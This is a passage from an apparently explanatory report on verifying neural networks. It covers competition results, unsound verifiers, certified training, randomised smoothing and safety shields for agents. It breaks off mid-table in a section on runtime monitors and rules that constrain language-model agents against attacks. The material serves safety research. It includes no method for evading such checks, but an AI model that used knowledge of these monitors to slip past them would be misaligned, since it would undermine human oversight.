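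Verification has also become faster for the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive in up to 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verifiers originally took from seconds to days to check one property, and sometimes never finished. The best ones now settle all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and many take about two seconds. Better hardware explains some of the speedup, but most of it comes from bounds that leave few ReLUs undecided.

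How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter instances in 2025, while an older tool, nnenum, solved 11%. So a designer has some control over how hard the proof is, which supports Omohundro's advice to build systems that are easy to verify.

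### The annual competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers since 2020. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark may add up to about six hours. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose 64 virtual processors and no graphics chip, or fewer processors and one graphics chip with 16 or 24 GB of memory. A correct answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

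In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and nine extended ones. The table gives results for the regular benchmarks, which had 2,699 instances in all.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 (95%) | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 (90%) | 5 | 17 |
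| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 (78%) | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 (69%) | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 (41%) | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 (59%) | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 (53%) | 55 | 437 |

The 95% figure slightly overstates the field's performance. One benchmark of very small networks supplied 1,080 of the instances, and without it α,β-CROWN's share is 92%. The tools' makers also vote on which benchmarks to include, and they may favour problems their tools can handle.

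The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and had no wrong answers. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Building a good verifier seems to take much less labour than it used to, though the team had decades of published methods to draw on.

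These benchmarks show how the results vary with the network and the question:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 91% | 99% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 63% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 65% | 80% |
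| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88% | 89% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

VGG16, the largest network in either year, has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet it was easier to verify. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 benchmark had only 18 questions, each with a time limit of about 20 minutes, and some let only one pixel vary. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed the questions that a simple method could answer.

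Many instances take little computation to solve. In 2026, one organiser entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops if neither settles the question. It solved 46% of the instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. A safety argument needs proofs, and most of them required methods that use more computation.

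The remaining cases can take very long to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, with 10,000 images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. Those failures alone would take one machine about 35 days. For one of the wider networks, the failure rate was 14%. If a classifier needs a millisecond per image, a 1,000-second check takes a million times as long as the classification. A developer could run such checks once before release for a few chosen properties, but hardly for every image a robot sees.

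### When a verifier is wrong

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that a property holds, it usually gives users nothing comparable to check, so they have to trust the program. In the competition, a false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Even that test was unreliable in 2025, when the organisers found that the same counterexample could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. They scored the results twice, once accepting only counterexamples that broke the property exactly and once allowing an error of one in a million. On one CIFAR-100 benchmark with 200 instances, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances had both a reported proof and a counterexample. NNV came first on that benchmark under the strict rule but last under the tolerant rule,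 with 19 wrong answers.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contained 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. CORA wrongly verified 18 of them and NeuralSAT 12. The strict rule gave both tools points for these errors, while the tolerant rule penalised all 30.

Rounding makes some of these disputes impossible to settle cleanly. It affects even the small worked example, where one half of the split gave y ≥ 0.8 − 1.1, which is exactly −0.3. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the result is −0.30000000000000004, so a program would fail to prove the property. That error is harmless, but rounding the other way could produce a false proof.

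For 2026 the organisers tightened the rule so that a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly when run in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns full points for the tool that found it, but doesn't count against other tools. Using a fixed environment makes the scoring repeatable, though it still rounds its calculations. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers that year and α,β-CROWN had one, on a new version of SoundnessBench. These counts include faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs.

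Wrong proofs can also go unnoticed. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack worked, so almost none of the remaining instances could expose an unsound tool. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is best treated as unconfirmed.

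One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) offers 912 pieces of neural network code for this purpose, written in C so that tools can analyse the rounded arithmetic a computer performs. A better remedy is to make verifiers output a proof that a small separate program can check, as Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. The competition's organisers call this a longer-term goal.

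### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are *transformers*, which represent each word as a weighted mixture of information from other words and compute the weights from the words themselves. This involves multiplying uncertain quantities together and applying exponentials to them, and straight-line bounds are looser for these operations than for a ReLU.

The competition's vision transformers are small even by the standards of 2017, with two or three layers, and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also replaced standard layer normalisation with a version that is easier to bound. Even so, among the tools with no known false proofs on these networks, the best settles only about three fifths of the questions.

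*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method certifies that the model's preferred next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change by a tiny amount. It estimates how the output responds to small changes, then widens its bounds by a safety factor. With a safety factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, no wrong certificates appeared in the tests, but the share of cases certified at a change of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

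The result is empirical because the safety factor comes from tests, not a theorem. The tests covered 150 inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 150 independent trials without an error support an error rate below about 2%, and choosing the factor after seeing the errors weakens that evidence. The property is also modest. A certificate covers only the original text, because replacing one word with another normally changes the numbers by much more than 0.002.

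Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny one-layer transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the model on every list proves its exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and lists of four this takes 16.8 million runs, and each extra position multiplies the work by 64. The researchers instead worked out what the model's parts do and proved that those parts produce the right answer for most lists. These proofs needed far less computing but gave weaker bounds. Much of the loss came from small, unexplained irregularities in the weights, because the researchers had to assume the worst case for each one and those worst cases added up.

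This is a sensible direction, since brute force won't work for long inputs. But it has been tried on models that do one trivial task, and the irregularities could be a much bigger problem in a network with many layers. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Nobody has published a sound proof of a useful property for a model of that size.

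### What the proved properties are about

Scale would be less of a worry if the properties were the right ones. Most competition instances concern *local robustness*. For a given input x̂ and a small number ε, the network must give the same answer for every x with

> |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

For images, ε is often 1/255 or 2/255, so each pixel's brightness may change by up to one or two of its 255 steps. Robustness to such small changes matters because attackers can make a classifier fail with changes too small to see. But the proof covers only the neighbourhood of one picture, not the same pedestrian from another angle. A network that misclassifies the picture also has the property if it gives the same wrong answer throughout that neighbourhood.

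Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, distinguish such *geometric* properties from *domain-specific* ones, which use the meaning of the inputs and outputs. For example, one domain-specific property of ACAS Xu requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property can be stated because the network has only five inputs, which are named quantities such as distance and speed. A network that takes camera images as input has no single input for the other aircraft's position, so the property can't be stated directly in terms of its inputs.

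One way around this is to attach a second network that generates the images from a few named variables. In a competition benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the generator takes the plane's position and heading, plus two variables that alter the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the controller. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but real runways may look different from those images.

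Some benchmarks come close to the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. In one, networks set generator outputs for a power grid, and the properties to be proved limit how far those outputs may violate the grid's physical constraints when demand varies. Another tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable throughout a region of states. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of those instances in both years. The whole system has six inputs and includes a third network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proof is about a controller in a learned world model.

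Verification is much harder for language. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that should recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to check whether the classifier accepts every point in the box. In 2025, the classifier failed this check for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, although the researchers had trained it to resist such failures.

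Neither outcome settles how the chatbot would behave, because a bad point in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside every box. People care about a specification for sentences, but the proof is about lists of numbers, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. The proof in this benchmark also covers only the small classifier of about 4,000 weights, and nobody has verified the language model that produces its inputs.

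For a general-purpose assistant, a safety argument might need a property such as "it never gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon". There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 GPT-2 tokens, and the dangerous ones don't form a box around any example. "Useful help" also isn't an inequality between output numbers. A developer could train another network to recognise it and try to prove that the assistant's answers always pass that network's check, but the proof would carry over all the second network's mistakes. Faster verifiers wouldn't solve this problem, because the property would still lack an adequate formal specification.

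### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks, people can check a model's answer without analysing the model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to give an answer and then prove to a simple verifier that it is right. With high probability, the verifier rejects a wrong answer from any model, even one designed to deceive it. But the rate at which the trained model succeeds in proving its right answers is only an average over typical inputs, and it depends on how well training went.

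Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose the model outputs 53 as the answer for 212 and 159, along with the multipliers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 53 and cannot be larger than 53. The check takes a few steps of arithmetic, regardless of the model's size.

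This works only where people can write such a verifier. Verifiers exist for many mathematical questions and for programs with a formal specification, but not for judging whether medical advice is good. A proof that an answer is correct also doesn't show that it is safe to release, since correct instructions for making a poison are still dangerous.

The method also reduces capability, because users lose every correct answer that the model can't prove. A small transformer without this training got the divisor right almost every time. After learning from examples of successful proofs, it could prove its answer for about 60% of inputs, and further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to about 78%. Training on examples that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it above 95%.

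## Training experiments: networks trained to be provable

A network can withstand strong attacks and still be nearly impossible to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained an image classifier with *adversarial training*, in which an attack program keeps altering the training pictures. Under attack, the classifier still gave the right answer for 72% of test pictures. But a complete verifier couldn't prove the classifier robust on any of the first ten, even with 1,000 seconds for each. *Certified training* aims to produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. It works on small image classifiers, but lowers their accuracy by anywhere from less than 1 percentage point to about 40.

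### Training against a bound

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and its score for "cat" on a picture of a cat is 2 points higher than its score for "dog". With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is this margin, so the picture's loss is 0.13. Now let an attacker change the brightness of every pixel by up to ε. The loss then depends on which margin goes into the formula:

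| Margin used | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 2 | 0.13 |
| Worst picture an attack has found | 1 | 0.31 |
| Worst picture that exists | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Lower limit from interval bounds | −1 | 1.31 |

Finding the permitted change to a picture that raises the loss most is intractable for a real network. Adversarial training uses the worst change an attack has found, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Basic certified training uses interval bounds to calculate an upper bound on that loss. If this upper bound is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class scores highest under every permitted change, which proves the network robust on that picture.

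A typical run has four stages:

1. The network trains briefly on the ordinary loss.
2. The program switches on the bound with ε at zero, where it equals the ordinary loss, and raises ε gradually over many passes through the data. Starting at full size would make training unstable, because the bounds in a new network are extremely wide.
3. Training continues at the full ε with smaller and smaller steps.
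4. A complete verifier checks the finished network on test pictures.

A network's *natural accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that it classifies correctly. Its *certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change to the picture alters the answer.

Training on the interval bound alone tends to produce inaccurate networks, so researchers have looked for milder losses. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which first attacks the picture and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the altered version. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) proposed MTL-IBP, a weighted average of the ordinary loss L on the attacked picture (L_adv) and the interval bound on L (L_ver).

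| Method | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Basic interval method (IBP) | κL + (1 − κ)L_ver, with κ falling as ε rises |
| SABR | L_ver for a box of radius λε near the attacked picture |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α)L_adv + αL_ver |

In the cat example, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.32 with α = 0.01 and 0.81 with α = 0.5, while the true worst case is 0.47. Because SABR and MTL-IBP losses can fall below the true worst case, a low loss doesn't prove that a network performs well in the worst case. The final guarantee is unaffected, since it depends only on the verifier that checks the finished network. A more accurate estimate of the worst case doesn't reliably produce a better network. When De Palma and colleagues varied α, the networks that best balanced ordinary and worst-case loss weren't always the ones with a training loss closest to the worst case.

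### Why loose bounds train better

In practice, intervals, the loosest bounds in use, have given higher natural and certified accuracy than tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds overstate the danger less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two other properties of a bound. The loss has to change continuously as the weights change, and it can't be too sensitive to them, because gradient descent takes small steps downhill.

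A common rule for choosing linear bounds can make them discontinuous in the network's weights. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 0.99, the rule uses a flat line at 0 as the lower bound. If z ranges from −1 to 1.01, the rule uses z itself, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in one weight can therefore make the unit's lower bound jump from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0.

According to the same paper, improving one of these properties often makes another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to solve this by smoothing the loss, but Mao and colleagues still found intervals most effective.

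Intervals also become tighter during training, because the network adapts to them. In Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at most 1.3% of the ReLUs had undecided signs when ε was 2/255. Intervals alone proved the network robust on 54.2% of the test photographs, and a complete verifier raised this only to 56.0%.

### A comparison across the whole trade-off

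Each method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy. Researchers had usually published results for one combination of settings per method, often tuned by hand, so a new method could look better only because its inventors had tuned it more carefully. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's *Pareto front*, the networks that no other network from that method beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

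The study compared the basic interval method, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds for the final output. The main experiments used the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each method and value of ε, an automatic optimiser tried 300 combinations of settings, in three runs of 100. It scored each combination by natural accuracy and by the number of pictures on which low-compute verifiers could prove the network robust. α,β-CROWN then checked the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

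The table gives natural and certified accuracy as percentages at both ends of each front. The figures for ordinary training are Mao and colleagues' results for the same architecture.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| Interval | 75.3 / 54.3 to 69.2 / 56.0 | 62.2 / 28.3 to 51.0 / 35.4 | 34.2 / 20.8 to 31.9 / 21.8 |
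| CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 to 76.3 / 60.9 | 61.4 / 28.7 to 49.7 / 34.8 | 32.4 / 20.7 to 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 to 79.9 / 64.5 | 59.1 / 28.7 to 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.3 / 23.1 to 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 to 79.1 / 64.6 | 58.8 / 32.6 to 51.9 / 35.7 | 39.8 / 30.5 to 39.8 / 30.7 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the gains of recent years were smaller than claimed, especially for large ε. At 8/255, MTL-IBP had led the interval method in published results by 4.4 points in natural accuracy and 0.5 in certified accuracy. After equal tuning, two comparable networks differed by only 1.6 and 0.2 points. The interval method had looked worse partly because later researchers had stopped shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the bounded one. Mao and colleagues had already found that, on handwritten digits, better tuning cut the newest methods' advantage in certified error from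 about 8% to 2.5%.

The gains at small ε are real, and on TinyImageNet they are larger than earlier work suggested. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, MTL-IBP had reached 36.0% natural and 27.7% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and the new search raised both by about 3 points or more. The best weight α for the interval loss also rose with ε, from 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 up to 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255.

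The comparison covers only interval-based methods. De Palma and colleagues list 54.8% natural and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 for SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how much its outputs can change when its input changes. That certified accuracy is higher than any in the table, but SortNet does worse than SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255.

All the accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test pictures, as is usual in this field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training pictures set aside for tuning, the fronts were almost always worse. They attribute the drop to overfitting in the original search, but training on fewer pictures may also explain some of it. The optimiser also trained each combination only once, so a lucky run could reach the front, and differences of less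 than half a point mean little.

### Where the accuracy goes

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy has a natural accuracy 12 points below that of an ordinarily trained network. A SABR network from the middle of its Pareto front loses only 9 points, with 82.0% natural and 64.1% certified accuracy. At 8/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy loses 39 points and misclassifies almost half of all unaltered pictures. On TinyImageNet the loss is 8 points, about a sixth of the ordinary network's accuracy.

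These figures keep the architecture fixed, so they understate the accuracy a developer would lose by choosing certified training over a better network. Large modern classifiers reach about 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Mao and colleagues' results let us separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making it provable. The table compares natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, a strong form of adversarial training, and MTL-IBP.

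| Training | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial | 89.2% | 79.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 54.3% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 2 points at 2/255 and 12 at 8/255. Making the network provable lowers it by a further 10 and 25 points, respectively. The provable networks are also less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained ones, at 67.7% compared with 72.4% at 2/255, and 36.0% compared with 42.5% at 8/255. So on these tests, a developer who wants protection only from known attacks does better with adversarial training alone. This comparison is approximate, because a stronger attack might cause more errors in the adversarially trained networks.

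Much of the accuracy loss from training networks to be provable comes from the bounds used in training. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weights make an interval 10 to 100 times wider. The network can keep the final interval narrow only by shrinking its weights or switching units off, which also removes information it needs for classification. Easing this pressure can raise both natural and certified accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' tests at 2/255, replacing the full interval loss with SABR's small boxes raised natural accuracy from 67.5% to 77.9% and certified accuracy from 56.0% to 63.6%. At 8/255, the same change raised natural accuracy by 4 points but barely changed certified accuracy.

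A lack of network capacity may explain part of the loss. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, MTL-IBP got 99.2% natural accuracy, against 99.5% for ordinary training. Mao and colleagues suggest that the network had spare capacity, but digits are also an easy task, since a dark stroke on a light background survives small changes. Widening the network has helped only modestly on CIFAR-10, where doubling the width of a SABR network gained less than 1 point on either measure in the results De Palma and colleagues collected.

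There is probably also a real conflict between robustness and accuracy. Müller and colleagues argue that a robust network has to ignore fine detail, even when that detail helps it recognise ordinary pictures. This would explain why adversarial training loses accuracy even though it uses no bounds. Mao and colleagues found that different methods fail on the same pictures. At 8/255, all six certified networks they compared failed to be provably right on 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. If the failures were independent, there would have been about 766 such pictures. Some pictures may be too close to another class, but all six methods use intervals, so the shared failures could also come from a shared weakness.

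### Training is cheap and checking is expensive

Mao and colleagues put the compute overhead per batch of pictures at 2 for interval training and 4 for CROWN-IBP. SABR and MTL-IBP also run attacks, so their overhead with M attack steps is M + 2, which is 3 for one step and 10 for eight. Adversarial training has an overhead of M + 1, so adding the interval bound to a network that already needs adversarial training takes fairly little extra compute.

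Verification took much longer than training. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours searching for good settings and 1,315 hours on complete verification of the ten networks they selected, using one H100 graphics chip at a time. Verification took about 130 hours per network, or 47 seconds per picture, compared with 7 seconds per picture for interval-trained networks. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, which used slower chips and a different verifier, MTL-IBP needed 10 hours of training and 75 hours of verification.

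Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total from 1,315 hours to 208 and left the front almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than tenfold, but in their own examples it is six- or sevenfold. They recommend that researchers concentrate on networks that can be handled by verifiers that need little compute.

That recommendation matters most for a system that needs a proof for each new input, where complete verification is too slow. At 2/255, complete verification proves 64.4% of test pictures robust for the MTL-IBP network, but intervals alone prove only 0.6%. Intervals alone prove 54.2% for the interval-trained network, so such a system would need that network despite its lower accuracy.

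### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, avoids bounding the network's layers altogether. The program adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the winning class has probability at least p, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any change of total size less than

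> r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The formula is exact, but p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. If 100,000 copies all give the same answer, the radius rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by about half. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

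The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to that of a single run. Interval and linear methods are much more restricted. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that these methods could handle few kinds of architecture until very recently.

Smoothing is weaker against changes that affect every pixel a little. A change of 2/255 in all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture has a total size of 0.43, and a change of 8/255 has a total size of 1.74. Covering the larger change requires σ of at least 0.46, even if all 100,000 noisy copies are classified the same way, and that much noise makes pictures hard to recognise. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with a smoothing method designed for this type of change. The smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 52.0%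 at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP.

### What carries over to language models

The percentages above can't be converted into an estimate for a large language model. They come from classifiers with roughly ten million weights that choose among at most 200 classes. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to other data or other kinds of permitted change.

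Harder image tasks already give much worse results. On a downscaled version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, De Palma and colleagues' best network had 22.7% natural accuracy and 13.3% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 1/255. Depth is another obstacle, because the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers, and language models have dozens. Some developers would tolerate a two- to threefold training overhead, but nobody has shown that the resulting language model would still be useful.

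As with the GPT-2 certificates, the range of permitted input changes is a bigger problem than the computation, because it would have to include rewordings. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss rose steeply when the permitted change grew from 2/255 to 8/255, even though changes of either size leave a picture looking almost the same to a person.

Smoothing could in principle be used with a language model of any size, as long as the model picks its output from a short list. A filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless could label many copies of a prompt, each with some words deleted at random, and take the majority label. A large enough majority would guarantee that changing a few words in the prompt could not change the result. Using 1,000 copies would take about 1,000 times as much compute per prompt. Voting has no obvious equivalent for free-form answers, since two runs rarely produce the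 same text.

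## Experiments with agents whose actions are constrained by rules

An agent takes many actions in a row, and one that looks harmless may make a later accident unavoidable. A *shield* is a program that prevents this by permitting only actions after which the agent can still stay safe. It is derived from a specification and a model of the agent's environment. Shields give strong guarantees in small, fully described environments, but language-model agents work in much messier ones. In some tests, rules that constrain these agents' actions have stopped nearly every attack, but the agents usually completed considerably fewer tasks.

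### How to build a shield

Suppose the delivery robot works on an icy pavement that is four cells long and three deep, with the road directly below row 3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| Row 2 | dry | ice | dry | dry |
| Row 3 | start (dry) | ice | customer (dry) | dry |

On each turn the robot stays put or moves one cell. On ice any command may fail, and the robot then slides one cell towards the road. Building the shield takes four steps:

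1. The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", and ¬ means "not", so "never enter the road" becomes G ¬road.
2. A program combines the rule with a model of the environment, which lists every possible result of each command in each cell.
3. The program marks the road as lost, then keeps marking any cell where every command could lead to a lost cell. B3 is lost because the robot may slide into the road whatever it does. B2 is then lost too, because the robot may slide from there to B3. The next pass marks nothing new, so ten of the 12 cells remain, and from each of them the robot can stay safe for ever.
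4. While the robot runs, the shield permits only commands whose possible results all lie within those ten cells.

A cruder rule might block only commands that could put the robot in the road immediately. It would let the robot step from A3 to B3, where no command is safe. The shield also checks one command at a time, but its list of safe cells includes only those from which the robot can stay out of the road indefinitely.

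The customer is two steps from the start across the ice, or six through row 1. The robot earns 10 for a delivery, loses 1 for each step, and loses 100 for sliding into the road, which ends the trip. If the chance of a slide is 1%, the icy route earns 6.9 on average and the long route earns 4. A robot trained only on reward learns to cross the ice. With the shield, it takes the long route and earns 42% less on average. The penalty alone would make it take the long route only if the chance of a slide were above about 3.6%.

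The shield also works during training. Over 10,000 training trips, an unshielded robot that crosses the ice slides into the road about 100 times, while a shielded one never does if the map of the ice is correct. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, consider this protection during training especially important when trial and error has physical or social consequences.

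### Avoiding a list of every state

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of pedestrians and the size of the grid. With one pedestrian on the pavement, the program has to consider 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of positions, and with six, about 36 million. A 100-by-100 grid with three pedestrians has 10¹⁶ combinations. Rules that depend on the past add more states, because the program must also track whether the relevant event has happened. This *state explosion* also affects the checking of software agents. Designers usually respond by merging states, which makes the shield more cautious, or by looking only a few steps ahead, which weakens the guarantee.

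A *control barrier function* replaces the list with a formula. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more in a safe region and negative in every forbidden state. The controller must keep

> dh/dt ≥ −γh,

so h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from the kerb and can change its speed instantly. With d as the distance to the kerb, we can use h = d − 0.5. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. When the network asks for more speed, a filter substitutes the nearest permitted value. Getting from 1.5 metres to 0.6 metres then takes 2.3 seconds instead of 0.9.

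The hard part is finding h. If the robot can brake by only 2 metres per second every second, h = d − 0.5 no longer works. When the robot is 0.55 metres from the kerb at full speed, h is still positive, but the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop. The formula has to include the speed v towards the kerb, as in h = d − 0.5 − v²/4. For most complicated machines, nobody can write such a formula by hand.

With a *learned certificate*, a neural network proposes h, and a verifier checks that h is negative in every forbidden state, that it is at least zero in every starting state, and that the controller never lets it fall below zero. If a check fails, the verifier returns a state where h fails, such as 0.55 metres at full speed, and the network trains on that state and proposes a new h. Once a sound verifier accepts h, it doesn't matter how the network found it. But the method is limited by what verifiers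 can handle, and the drone benchmark that α,β-CROWN solved has only six inputs. The proof also relies on a model of the machine's physics, just as the grid shield relies on its map of the ice.

### Faulty perception and measured results

A shield acts on the state the sensors report. If the camera system classifies ice as dry pavement, the shield will permit the step onto it. The designer can make the shield allow for errors, but the robot can then do less. Suppose the position reading may be off by one column. When the reading is C1, the robot may really be in B1, where a move towards the road leads onto the ice, so the shield must forbid that move. The robot can still go down column D, but it can't take the last step west to the customer, because it may already have reached the customer, and another step west would take it onto B3.

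Marra and colleagues describe a subtler fault, in which a network's internal symbols don't mean what the rule's author thinks. A driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because the correct action is the same. The rules work until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

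When perception is uncertain, designers often settle for limiting the probability of a violation. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to judge whether the situation is safe, estimate its error rate on a separate set of labelled examples, and choose the best action whose estimated risk is below a limit. In reinforcement learning, their method was up to 140 times safer than earlier ones at similar performance. It was up to 28 times safer in production planning and up to three times safer in text generation. The ratios were largest at very strict limits, where the rates of harm being compared are tiny. The guarantee needs labelled data that resembles real use. By the earlier rule of thumb, supporting a 1% limit takes about 300 clean examples.

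*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models. The table gives results for three systems that monitor or restrict an agent as it runs.

| System | Setting | Effect on safety | Task success | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | Household agents | 65% less unsafe behaviour | 80.4% of tasks completed | Not reported |
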